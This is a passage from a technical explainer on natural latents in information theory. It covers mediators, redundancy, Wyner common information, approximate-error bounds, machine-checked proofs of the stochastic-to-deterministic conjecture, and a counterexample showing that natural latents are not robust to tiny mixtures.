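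The maximal correlation of X1 and X2 is the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. Karakasis and Saad report Witsenhausen's result that, under mild conditions, a nonconstant common part exists exactly when the maximal correlation is 1. It is 0.8 for the noisy copy. For a normal pair, it is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, so nonlinear functions of the two variables cannot correlate more strongly than the variables themselves.

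### Natural latents

The common part never includes a private detail of one observable, but the observables may still be dependent given it. A copy of one observable removes that dependence but includes private details. Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent as one that is both a mediator and redundant. Their example of a latent that is only redundant is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which can be read from any small patch of the bicycle's frame. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is their example of a latent that is both. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are independent.

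The two requirements fit together because every mediator determines every redundant latent. Kumar and colleagues proved this for two observables, and Wentworth and Lorell prove a general version that also covers small errors. The exact case takes only a few lines. Let Λ be a mediator and let W = f(X1) = g(X2) be redundant. Choose a value of Λ that has positive probability and any value w, and let p be the probability that W equals w given that value of Λ. Both f(X1) and g(X2) then equal w with probability p. They are independent given Λ, so they both equal w with probability p². But they are always equal to each other, so this probability must also be p. The equation

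p² = p

has only the solutions 0 and 1. Each value of Λ therefore allows just one value of W, which makes W a function of Λ.

Informally, the two observables share anything they both reveal, and a mediator has to account for everything they share. With more than two observables, the proof needs only two of them to reveal W, so every mediator for the three pairwise bits determines all three bits.

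Three corollaries follow for a natural latent Λ:

- Λ is the smallest mediator. It is redundant, so every other mediator determines it.
- Λ is the largest redundant latent. It is a mediator, so it determines every other redundant latent.
- Λ is unique up to relabelling, because any two natural latents determine each other.

The largest redundant latent is the common part, so a natural latent, when one exists, is the common part. By the first corollary, the natural latent is also a function of every other mediator. A function of a variable cannot exceed that variable in number of values, entropy or information about the observables, so no other mediator has less of any of these than the natural latent.

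Being the smallest mediator in this sense is a much stronger condition than having the least entropy. In the noisy copy, the lopsided mediator has the least entropy, but a copy of X1 does not determine it. No mediator for the noisy copy is a function of all the others. Such a mediator would have to be a function of X1 and also of X2, and only a constant is a function of both.

### Translation between two agents

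Wentworth and Lorell developed natural latents to find conditions that would guarantee that concepts can be translated from one model to another. Two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In practice, though, concepts often do carry over. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already identified most of the candidate meanings. Separately trained neural networks also seem to converge on similar internal representations.

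Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution but may use different mediators. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, Bob's mediator determines it, by the first corollary. The proof of the converse uses the trivial latents X1 and X2. Each is a mediator, so Bob might be using either one. For Alice to be certain, her latent must therefore be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which makes it redundant. It is also a mediator by assumption, so it is natural.

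The copies that trivially satisfy conditional independence therefore also determine which latents are safe to translate. In the noisy-copy example, translation fails because there is no redundancy. Suppose Alice uses the symmetric latent, which carries the least information of any mediator, and Bob uses X1. Alice's latent differs from X1 with probability 0.053, so Bob's latent leaves 0.298 bits of uncertainty about hers. Choosing a different mediator would not help Alice, because no mediator in this example is safe to translate.

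The converse depends on Bob being free to use a trivial latent, so it can fail if his latents are restricted. In the example where X1 is a fair bit and X2 reports it correctly but is missing 30% of the time, suppose Alice knows that Bob's mediator has only two values. By Wang and Yuan's test, a copy of X1 is the only such mediator, apart from relabelling. Alice can therefore use X1 and be sure that Bob's latent determines it, although X2 often fails to reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this dependence when they say that natural latents are the only ones with the guarantee "absent further constraints". It would be strange for an agent to explain two observables by memorising one of them, so the converse matters most when Alice knows nothing about how Bob builds his models. The guarantee for natural latents holds whichever mediator Bob uses.

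The guarantee has three other limits. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into X1 and X2. Bob's latent must account for all the dependence between X1 and X2. And the theorem establishes only that a translation exists, so Alice and Bob still have to work out which of their words refer to which latents. Wentworth and Lorell apply the result to successive scientific theories. If the old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly and the new one fully explains how they are related, any natural latent of those parts in the old theory is a function of whatever replaces it in the new theory.

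### More than two observables

With three or more observables, X1 alone may not be a mediator, because it can leave X2 and X3 dependent on each other. Bob's trivial options are instead the copies of all the observables but one. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* applies the argument to two agents who study the same spreadsheet, with a sample in each row and a feature in each column. Bob might use all the columns except the first as his latent, or all except the second, and so on. Alice's latent must be a function of each of these copies, so it must be computable with any one column missing.

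This condition is weak redundancy, which requires the observables to reveal the latent when any one of them is left out. Strong redundancy, which Wentworth and Lorell use in their definition of a natural latent, requires each observable to reveal the latent on its own. For two observables the conditions are identical, because leaving one out leaves only the other. For more than two, strong redundancy implies weak redundancy but not the reverse, and the translation argument establishes only weak redundancy.

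Weak redundancy is also enough for the guarantee in the exact case. Suppose Alice's latent is weakly redundant, and take any value of Bob's mediator. The observables are independent given that value, so their possible combinations form a grid, in which each observable can take any of its possible values regardless of the others. One can move between any two points while staying in the grid by changing one observable at a time. No step changes Alice's latent, because the other observables determine it. Alice's latent is therefore constant over the grid, so it is a function of Bob's mediator. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* reaches a slightly weaker conclusion, that one can compute Alice's latent from Bob's together with independent noise, because it relies on a theorem for latents that may themselves be noisy.

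A minimal mediator, one that is a function of every other mediator, is thus the same thing as a weakly redundant mediator. Both kinds of redundancy also have a version of the block picture. List the possible combinations of values and link some of them:

- For strong redundancy, link two combinations if they agree on at least one observable.
- For weak redundancy, link two combinations if they differ in only one observable.

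In each case, the largest redundant latent is the label of the connected group. The strong rule makes more links, so its groups are fewer and larger. A natural latent of either strength exists only if the observables are independent within every group formed by that rule. The label is then also a mediator, which makes it a natural latent.

### How far a copy falls short

A full copy of the data is always a mediator, so whether it is natural depends only on redundancy. Its shortfall is the uncertainty about the copy that remains after seeing the observables that are supposed to reveal it. For strong redundancy this is the entropy of all the other observables given Xi:

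H(X | Xi) = H(X) − H(Xi).

For weak redundancy it is the entropy of the missing observable given the rest:

H(X | all but Xi) = H(Xi | all but Xi).

The table gives both shortfalls in bits for each of the four test distributions, and the natural latent where one exists. Neither shortfall depends on the choice of i.

| Distribution | Strong shortfall of a full copy | Weak shortfall of a full copy | Strong natural latent | Weak natural latent |
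|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit | 1 | 1 | A | A |
| Noisy copy | 0.469 | 0.469 | None | None |
| Three pairwise bits | 1 | 0 | None | Full copy |
| Parity triple | 1 | 0 | None | Full copy |

In the shared bit example, the requirement rules out copies of the observables and admits the bit A, without any limit on the latent's size. The full copy fails by 1 bit because each observable lacks the other's private bit. A copy of X1 alone fails by the same amount for someone who sees only X2.

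In the parity triple, any two bits determine the third, so a full copy of the triple passes the weak test. No two of the four possible combinations differ in only one bit, so the weak rule links none of them and each is its own group. Every two combinations agree on exactly one bit, so the strong rule links all four into a single group. Only the constant latent is therefore strongly redundant, and it is not a mediator.

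The same is true of the three pairwise bits. Each of U, V and T appears in two of the three observables, so any two observables together contain all three bits, and a full copy passes the weak test. But no bit appears in all three observables, so only the constant latent passes the strong test.

Weak redundancy still excludes some copies. Suppose that each observable in the pairwise example also contained a private fair bit. A full copy would then fail the weak test by 1 bit, because when one observable is dropped, the other two would not reveal its private bit. The weak natural latent would be U, V and T without the private bits.

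Strong redundancy can distinguish distributions that have the same entropies. In James and Crutchfield's distribution, each observable holds one common bit and one bit from a parity triple. Its entropies are the same as those of the three pairwise bits, and in both distributions every mediator determines all the data. But the common part has 1 bit of entropy in James and Crutchfield's distribution and is constant for the three pairwise bits.

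The choice between weak and strong redundancy depends on whether a latent has to exist. For the hallway lamp, weak redundancy allows the positions of the two switches as a latent, while strong redundancy leaves no natural latent. But any single observable would reveal a strong natural latent, so it is closer to the ordinary idea of what several things have in common.

### When an exact natural latent exists

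For two observables, an exact natural latent exists when the observables are independent given their common part. Wentworth and Lorell state this condition as independence given the shared value of a deterministic constraint, a relation f(X1) = g(X2) that always holds. Each block in the table of joint probabilities corresponds to one shared value, and the rows within a block must be proportional to one another.

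In this case, and only in this case, the entropy of the common part, the mutual information and the Wyner common information are all equal. One direction is short. If Λ is natural, it leaves no dependence, so the split of the mutual information gives

I(X1; X2) = H(Λ) + 0.

Since Λ is the common part, its entropy equals the mutual information. Λ is also a mediator that carries H(Λ) bits about the observables. No mediator can carry less than the mutual information, so the Wyner common information also equals H(Λ).

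For the other direction, suppose first that the entropy of the common part equals the mutual information. The observables are then independent given the common part, so it is a mediator and therefore natural.

Suppose instead that the Wyner common information equals the mutual information. The identity for mediators from the previous section was

I(X1, X2; Λ) = I(X1; X2) + I(X1; Λ | X2) + I(X2; Λ | X1),

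so for the mediator that attains the minimum, the last two terms are both zero. This means that either observable alone tells us as much about Λ as both do together. It does not yet make Λ redundant, because Λ may contain randomness that neither observable reveals. In the shared bit example, A together with a hundred coin tosses also makes both terms zero.

The block label removes this randomness. Whenever x1 and x2 can occur together, they must give the same probabilities for the values of Λ. These probabilities are therefore constant throughout a block, where Λ varies only by noise independent of the observables. Λ also determines the block label, because Λ is a mediator and the block label is redundant. Λ and the block label therefore carry the same information about the observables. Since the observables are independent given Λ, they are also independent given the block label, which is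 therefore a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell originally used this looser form of redundancy, in which a latent may contain noise, so that their results would cover as many real cases as possible. They later switched to the stricter form because the guarantees for noisy latents all needed an awkward caveat. The argument above shows that the choice does not affect whether an exact natural latent exists. Karakasis and Saad describe a similar relaxation of the common part, due to Kleinman and colleagues, which requires only that the two observables give the same probabilities for W. For observables with finitely many values, the block argument shows that this relaxation gains nothing when the requirement holds exactly, because W can then reveal no more about an observable than which block it is in.

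The table compares the three quantities, in bits, for the pairs in this and the previous section.

| Pair of observables | Entropy of the common part | Mutual information | Wyner common information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy copy | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| The two actors' illnesses | 0 | 0.058 | 0.264 |
| A bit and its report, missing 30% of the time | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Normal pair with correlation 0.9 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.12 |

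With more than two observables, a strong natural latent exists when they are all independent given the part common to all of them. The entropy of this common part then equals both the Wyner common information and the mutual information between any two observables. The total correlation is larger because it counts the shared information once for each observable after the first.

### Gases, dice and dogs

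Only the shared bit in that table has an exact natural latent, and it was built to have one. In a joint distribution with randomly chosen probabilities, every combination of values is almost certainly possible, so the only redundant latent is the constant. An exact natural latent then exists only if the observables are independent, in which case there is no dependence for it to explain.

The condition is also fragile. Suppose that each observable in the shared bit example independently misreports A one time in a thousand. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.979, but every combination of values becomes possible, so the entropy of the common part drops from 1 bit to zero. A little noise in any measurement has the same effect. Taken literally, then, the requirement rejects almost every other latent along with the copies.

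Wentworth and Lorell accept that exact natural latents are rare, but reply that the interesting cases are approximate. They relax the redundancy condition so that each observable may leave a little uncertainty about the latent, and they allow the observables to remain slightly dependent given the latent. With the occasional misreports, the original A is still a mediator, and each observable leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it.

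Gas temperature is one example. Measuring one chunk of the gas gives a very precise but not exact estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are only approximately independent given the temperature. Another example is a random process that changes on two timescales. If some component of the state almost certainly persists over a long interval while everything else gets thoroughly mixed, that component is approximately a natural latent between the states at the start and end of the interval.

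One roll of the biased die gives very little information about the bias, so strong redundancy fails badly if each roll is an observable. Among 1,000 rolls, any 999 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately weakly redundant. But Wentworth and Lorell's bound on the resulting error grows with the number of observables, and they recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. Each half then gives a good estimate of the bias by itself. Wentworth and Lorell treat the concept of a dog in the same way. A single dog does not reveal the general statistical properties of dogs, but a random set of 1,000 or 10,000 does, so these properties are approximately a natural latent between large random sets of dogs.

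Grouping observables can also make the tainted food nearly redundant. Knowing whether one actor is ill leaves 0.306 of the 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the food, so the food is far from redundant between two actors. But suppose that two tables of ten people eat the same food and fall ill at the same rates as the actors. The number of ill people at either table then leaves less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the food, and the tables are still independent given the food.

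The reply is convincing for systems like these, in which many parts carry the same information and one can pool enough of them. It does not help with a single pair of weakly related variables, such as the illnesses of two actors when nobody else ate at the restaurant. It also reintroduces a choice by the analyst, who must decide which measurements to group into an observable, much as a cap on the number of values requires choosing k. In the die example, this decision determines whether the bias counts as strongly redundant. Translation requires Alice and Bob to choose compatible groupings, although for the die almost any split into two large groups would give the same latent.

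*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that a small change in the joint distribution can replace one approximate natural latent with a very different one.

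## Allowing small errors

Real data never satisfy conditional independence exactly. Even if tainted food is the only cause linking the two actors' illnesses, a record of 1,000 nights will contain slightly more or fewer joint illnesses than independence predicts. The observed frequencies will average about 0.0014 bits of leftover dependence given the food, although the true distribution has none. A longer record shrinks this dependence but doesn't remove it. Exact redundancy is more fragile still, because even rare misreports of a shared bit reduce the common part to a constant.

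A practical search therefore needs a tolerance, but a loose one admits trivial latents again. The constant latent removes none of the dependence, so it passes once the tolerance reaches the total correlation. For the actors, the total correlation is 0.058 bits. A researcher who accepted 0.06 bits of leftover dependence would conclude that the actors' illnesses need no explanation, although the actors fall ill together two and a half times as often as they would if their illnesses were independent. Setting the tolerance as a fraction of the total correlation excludes the constant latent, but copies still pass because they leave no dependence.

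### Paying for leftover dependence

Wyner proposed a version of his criterion with a tolerance in his original paper, and Sula and Gastpar study it under the name relaxed Wyner common information. It is the least information a latent can carry while leaving at most γ bits of dependence:

C_γ(X1; X2) = min I(X1, X2; Λ), over all latents with I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ γ.

At γ = 0 this is the ordinary Wyner common information. Once γ reaches the mutual information I(X1; X2), it is zero, and the constant latent attains it. In between, it is at least I(X1; X2) − γ. This bound follows from the formula that Ver Steeg and Galstyan use to score a latent, which for two observables is

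I(X1; X2) − I(X1; X2 | Λ) = I(X1; Λ) + I(X2; Λ) − I(X; Λ).

I(X1; Λ) and I(X2; Λ) are each at most I(X; Λ), so the right side is too. Each bit of information the latent contains about X therefore removes at most one bit of dependence.

Instead of fixing a tolerance, one can put a price β on each bit of leftover dependence and minimise

I(X; Λ) + β TC(X | Λ).

For a pair, the constant latent minimises this sum whenever β is at most 1. By the bound just derived, TC(X | Λ) ≥ I(X1; X2) − I(X; Λ), so the sum is at least

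β I(X1; X2) + (1 − β) I(X; Λ).

The second term is not negative when β ≤ 1, and the first is the constant latent's objective value. If β is below 1, every latent that carries any information has a higher objective value. At β = 1 there can be ties. In the shared bit example, the bit A carries 1 bit of information and the constant latent leaves 1 bit of dependence, so A has the lower objective value only when β exceeds 1.

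That example has the lowest threshold possible for a pair. In the noisy copy, the lowest score for an exact mediator is 0.873 bits and the constant latent's score is 0.531β, so no exact mediator has a lower score than the constant latent until β exceeds 1.64. With n observables, one bit of information can remove up to n − 1 bits of dependence, so the same argument guarantees that the constant latent is optimal only for β up to 1/(n − 1). Three copies of one coin flip reach this limit. Using the flip as the latent gives a score of 1 bit and the constant latent gives 2β, so the flip has the lower score once β exceeds 1/2.

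For a normal pair with positive correlation ρ, Sula and Gastpar cite a stronger inequality that holds for any latent:

(1 + ρ) I(X; Λ) ≥ I(X1; Λ) + I(X2; Λ).

Each bit of information then removes at most ρ bits of dependence, which raises the threshold on β to 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.49, the constant latent is best for any β up to about 2.04.

Sula and Gastpar also solve the relaxed problem for normal pairs. Let r be the correlation that remains between the observables once the latent is known, so that the leftover dependence is −½ log2(1 − r²). The least information is then

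½ log2 [(1 + ρ)(1 − r) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + r))].

When the penalty β is above 1/ρ, the best latent leaves a correlation of r = 1/β. No finite penalty therefore produces an exact mediator, although a high one comes close. At β = 10, the remaining correlation is 0.1, or 0.007 bits of dependence. For a pair with an original correlation of 0.9, this latent carries 1.98 bits, while an exact mediator needs 2.12.

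With several independent normal pairs, the same latent must cover all of them. Sula and Gastpar find that the best latent reduces every strong correlation to one common level and ignores the pairs already below it. If three pairs have correlations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 and β is 2, the latent leaves correlations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. In effect, the weakest pair gets the constant latent, however much data shows that it is correlated. This suits a compact summary, but a scientist looking for causes might care most about the weak correlation.

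### Two measures of redundancy error

Natural latents need a tolerance for redundancy as well as for mediation. The deterministic errors of a latent are

H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2),

the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one observable. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses this quantity to define what it means for one variable to approximately determine another, and leaves open whether the definition implies that a function of the first usually equals the second. It does, because the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits.

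The stochastic errors are

I(Λ; X1 | X2) and I(Λ; X2 | X1),

the information that one observable adds about the latent for someone who already knows the other. The two measures differ by the latent's own randomness:

H(Λ | X2) = I(Λ; X1 | X2) + H(Λ | X1, X2).

When the latent is a function of the data, the last term is zero and the stochastic and deterministic errors are equal. Adding a hundred coin tosses to the latent raises each deterministic error by 100 bits but leaves the stochastic errors unchanged. In the noisy copy, the symmetric latent has stochastic errors of 0.171 bits and deterministic errors of 0.298 bits. The difference of 0.127 bits is the randomness in the latent that hides private details.

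A loose tolerance on these errors admits any function of the pair. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, point out that if Λ is a function of X1 and X2 together, then

H(Λ | X1) ≤ H(X2 | X1) and H(Λ | X2) ≤ H(X1 | X2).

If Λ is a function of X1 and X2, the uncertainty about Λ given X1 is at most the uncertainty about X2 given X1, and the same holds with X1 and X2 swapped. Once the tolerance exceeds both of these conditional entropies, every function of the pair passes the redundancy test. A full copy of the pair is also a mediator, so it passes every test. Conditioning on a function of the pair can also increase the dependence between X1 and X2, so Gillen and Harwood are wrong to claim that the remaining dependence never exceeds their mutual information. For example, two independent fair bits have no mutual information,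 but conditioning on their exclusive-or creates 1 bit of dependence between them.

A copy of one observable needs even less tolerance. A copy of X1 has a single nonzero error, H(X1 | X2), and the constant latent's only error is I(X1; X2). Some trivial latent therefore passes whenever the tolerance is at least the smallest of

I(X1; X2), H(X1 | X2) and H(X2 | X1).

In the noisy copy with a flip rate of 0.1, this is 0.469 bits. For any other flip rate it is at most 0.5 bits, so a tolerance of half a bit per error excludes nothing in this family of distributions. In the shared bit example, the smallest of the three is 1 bit and A has no error, so any tolerance below 1 bit separates A from the copies.

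### Coins and dice

With these errors, the theorem that every mediator determines every redundant latent becomes an inequality. If W is the nearly redundant latent and Λ the approximate mediator, then

H(W | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(W | X1) + H(W | X2).

To prove it, split H(W | Λ) into I(W; X1 | Λ) and H(W | X1, Λ). The second part is at most H(W | X1). The first can only grow if we add X2 to W, and the chain rule then gives

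I(W; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(W; X1 | X2, Λ),

whose last term is at most H(W | X2).

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The observables are the two batches, and the bias is an exact mediator between them. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Most of that uncertainty comes from cases where the bias is close to one half and the two medians can easily disagree.

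Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem with the larger of the two redundancy errors counted twice, so their bound on the uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.12 bits. The inequality above gives a bound of 0.058 bits because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

The batches are essential. If the latent is whether the coin's bias is above one half, a single flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about it, but 1,000 flips leave only about 0.04. Grouping die rolls, as Wentworth and Lorell recommend, has the same benefit.

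However, grouping the flips does not make this latent a mediator. Each batch gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias, so the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. Knowing only whether the bias is above or below one half leaves nearly 3 of those bits shared. To remove the rest, the latent must specify the bias more finely, but a batch of flips can't determine the finer digits.

The full bias removes all the dependence, but it is not redundant, even for large batches. Its deterministic errors are infinite because no finite number of flips determines a real number. Its stochastic errors are finite but do not shrink as the batches grow. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* explains why. Adding a second batch of the same size doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate. Halving the variance gives half a bit of information about the bias, whether the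 batches contain a hundred flips or a million. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, so the error is about 2.5 bits.

Splitting the flips differently doesn't remove this error either. If each of 1,000 flips is a separate observable and the latent need only satisfy weak redundancy, leaving out one flip gives an error of about 0.0007 bits, but the thousand errors still add up to about 0.7 bits, compared with 1 bit when the flips are split into two halves. So the bias is a natural latent between two large groups of flips only if half a bit counts as small. Half a bit may well be small relative to the information the groups share, which keeps growing with their size.

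### A floor under both errors

The half bit is an instance of a general relation between the errors. Expanding the two stochastic errors with the chain rule gives, for any latent and any pair,

I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) = I(X; Λ) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ).

For a fixed amount of leftover dependence, the latent with the least total redundancy error is thus the one that carries the least information. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* combines this identity with Sula and Gastpar's solution to find the best trade-off for a normal pair. If the latent leaves a correlation r between the observables, at least one of its stochastic errors is no smaller than

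½ log2 [(1 + ρ) / (1 + r)],

and a symmetric, normally distributed latent attains this value for both. The table shows the trade-off for a pair with a correlation of 0.9.

| Correlation left by the latent | Leftover dependence | Information in the latent | Each redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.12 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 1.98 | 0.39 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| 0.47 | 0.18 | 1.38 | 0.18 |
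| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns are in bits. At the top of the table, accepting 0.1 bits of leftover dependence almost halves the redundancy errors. In the fourth row, all three errors are equal, and no latent for this pair can have all of them below 0.18 bits.

As the correlation rises towards 1, the redundancy error of the best exact mediator rises towards half a bit and the balanced error towards 0.21. At a correlation of exactly 1, both errors drop to zero, because the observables are then the same variable and a copy of it is redundant. Two nearly identical measurements are therefore worse than two moderately correlated ones for finding a latent that explains all the correlation between them and can be recovered from either one.

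*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* concludes that every shared concept in a noisy world has an error floor set by the noise. That is true for the normal pairs it solves, but the size of the floor also depends on the shape of the distribution. Discrete structure tolerates a little noise much better than a continuous quantity does. In the shared bit example with A misreported one time in a thousand, A itself has stochastic errors of about 0.009 bits and no leftover dependence.

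The identity also connects the errors to the price β. Adding the leftover dependence to both sides makes the total of all three stochastic errors equal to

I(X; Λ) + 2 I(X1; X2 | Λ) − I(X1; X2).

The last term does not depend on the latent, so minimising the total is the same as minimising the weighted sum with β = 2. For a normal pair, the constant latent is best when β is at most 1/ρ, so it has the least total error when the correlation ρ is 0.5 or less. Above 0.5, the best latent leaves a correlation of exactly 0.5.

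### Entropy as a dial

Daniel C, in *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, describes the latent's entropy as the setting that trades one kind of error against the other. Write S for the sum of I(Xi; Λ) over all n observables. The deterministic errors add up to

n H(Λ) − S,

and the leftover dependence is

TC(X) + I(X; Λ) − S.

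If Λ is a function of the data, I(X; Λ) equals H(Λ). Among functions with the same entropy, the one with the largest S therefore minimizes both kinds of error, so the two trade off only when the entropy changes. More entropy tends to reduce the leftover dependence but increase the redundancy errors.

On this account, the two conditions conflict only over a range of latent entropies. The range starts at the entropy of the common part, because a latent can have up to that much entropy with no redundancy error. It ends at the least entropy of any mediator, because beyond that point extra entropy has no dependence left to remove. An exact natural latent exists when the two ends are equal, as they are at 1 bit in the shared bit example. In the noisy copy, the range runs from 0 to 0.991 bits, which correctly indicates that no latent comes close to satisfying both conditions.

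The noisy copy also shows three limits of the account. One concerns latents with randomness of their own, whose entropy can be larger than I(X; Λ). The symmetric latent and a copy of X1 are both exact mediators with 1 bit of entropy, but S is 1.404 for the symmetric latent and 1.531 for the copy. A latent can therefore be an exact mediator without having the largest S for its entropy.

Daniel C also equates the mediator of least entropy with the minimal mediator, the one that is a function of every other mediator. A minimal mediator has the least entropy if it exists, but it may not exist. The noisy copy has two least-entropy mediators, the lopsided one and its mirror image, but no minimal mediator. A search for least entropy will therefore always return a mediator, but the result guarantees translation between agents only if someone also checks that it is redundant.

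The dial also has very few settings if the latent must be a function of the data. The four combinations of the noisy copy can be drawn as the corners of a square, with 00 next to 01 and 10, so that each side joins two combinations that share one bit. A function separates a side if it gives the two ends different values. Someone who sees only the shared bit then can't tell which value the function has. Each separated side adds half of h to the total redundancy error, where h is the entropy of a coin with the flip rate as its bias. No function can separate just one side, because the other three sides also connect its ends, so the value must change along at least one of them. Every function that is not constant therefore separates at least two sides, and its redundancy errors total at least h, which is 0.469 bits at a flip rate of 0.1.

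| Function of the two bits | Redundancy errors, total | Leftover dependence | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Copy of X1 or of X2 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Whether both bits are 1 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.476 |
| Copy of both | 0.938 | 0 | 0.938 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.938 | 1 | 1.938 |

A copy of one observable reaches the minimum of h bits and leaves no dependence between the observables, so no other function that varies has a lower total error. The constant latent's total error is the mutual information, 1 − h bits. The copy therefore has the lower total error when h is below 0.5, which corresponds to a flip rate below about 0.11. Above that rate, the constant latent has the lower total error.

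So minimizing the total error on the noisy copy selects a trivial latent at every flip rate, rather than hidden structure. Redundancy excluded copies when it had to hold exactly, but when its error is only one term in the total, violating it can add less error than leaving the bits dependent.

A latent with its own randomness can do better by the stochastic measure. At the changeover rate of 0.11, suppose Λ equals the shared value with probability 0.95 when the bits agree and is a fair coin flip when they differ. Its leftover dependence is 0.07 bits and each stochastic redundancy error is about 0.10, for a total of 0.275, compared with 0.5 each for the copy and the constant latent.

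### From noisy latents to functions of the data

In the exact case, a good latent under the stochastic measure always implies a good function of the data, because the label of the block in the table of joint probabilities can replace any natural latent that has extra noise. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this also holds approximately, with the total error growing by at most a constant factor. They cared about this because stochastic errors are easier to test in a dataset, while the deterministic version gives cleaner guarantees about translation. To test the stochastic errors, one can look for three variables, each of which nearly mediates between the other two.

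They offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and in August 2025 published one of their own with a factor of 9. They first replaced Λ with a fresh sample from P(Λ | X1). The new latent depends on the data only through X1, so one of its stochastic errors is exactly zero. They believed they had shown that the other errors grow only slightly. They then reduced the errors as far as possible and merged latent values, which left a function of X1.

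Gillen and Harwood had planned to work on the bounty but instead tried to improve the published bound. After about twenty hours, they found that the redrawing step was wrong. It approximated a divergence by a quadratic formula, which is accurate when the difference between two probabilities is small relative to their size. The proof shrank the probabilities along with the differences between them, so the relative difference never became small. With Lorell's help, they built examples in which redrawing multiplies the redundancy error by an arbitrarily large factor.

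That left the conjecture open, but the evidence still favoured it. In Gillen and Harwood's searches over two bits, the best function never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best latent of any kind. The noisy copy reaches that ratio at a flip rate of 0.11, since 0.5 divided by 0.275 is about 1.82. Searches over pairs with three values each gave a maximum of around 1.79, but these results are less reliable because the optimiser often got stuck.

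At the end of October 2025, Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* repaired the redrawing step by measuring error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and never exceeds 1 bit. By this measure, each error after redrawing is at most five times the sum of the original errors. The repair did not settle the original conjecture, and Lorell was unsure whether the new measure was the right one.

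In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell obtained a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It establishes that for any two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some function f of the observables satisfies

total deterministic error of f ≤ 1771 × total stochastic error of Λ,

where both totals include the leftover dependence. Others soon lowered the constant, first to 698 and then to 96, again with machine-checked proofs. It cannot go below 1.948, slightly more than the earlier searches had suggested, and Lorell expects the true value to be somewhere between 2 and 5.

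Another Lean proof extends the result to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on their number. It covers strong redundancy, weak redundancy and everything in between.

The theorem settles the question in principle, but its constant of 96 is too large to be useful for most of the distributions considered here. In the shared bit example with occasional misreports, A has a total stochastic error of about 0.019 bits. Multiplying by 96 gives 1.8 bits, a weaker guarantee than the 0.98 bits that the constant latent already provides. The actual loss is tiny, since reading A from X1 is a function of the data and has a total error of 0.021 bits. The existing proofs are also long and give little insight into why the theorem is true, which is one reason Lorell wants a smaller constant.

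Requiring a function to leave no more dependence than Λ does can make its redundancy errors arbitrarily many times larger than Λ's. The noisy copy with a flip rate of 0.1 shows this. Suppose Λ equals X1 on a random 1% of occasions and is blank otherwise. It leaves 99% of the mutual information, or 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors total only 0.005 bits. The constant latent leaves 0.531 bits, which is slightly too much, and every other function has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times those of Λ. If Λ revealed X1 half as often, the ratio would double.

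The failure comes from the hard limit on leftover dependence. A latent with its own randomness can reach any compromise between a copy and a blank by being each some of the time, while a deterministic function has to be one or the other. Raising this limit slightly lets the constant latent qualify again, which is why the theorem about total error is unaffected.

### Tiny mixtures

All these results assume that every agent has the same joint distribution. Two agents who learned from different data will have only approximately the same distribution, and one might expect their natural latents to agree approximately too.

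*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with two observables, X1 and X2, of a million bits each. X1 is a million fair coin tosses. Alice thinks X2 is almost certainly an exact copy of X1, while Bob thinks the two are almost certainly independent. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

For Alice, a copy of X1 is very nearly a natural latent. It is an exact mediator, and X2 determines it except in the one case in a quadrillion where X1 and X2 are independent. For Bob, the constant latent is just as good, since it leaves only about a billionth of a bit of dependence between X1 and X2. Alice's latent holds a million bits of information about the observables and Bob's holds none, yet the divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Larger versions of the example make the natural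 latents arbitrarily precise and the gap between them exponentially large compared with the divergence.

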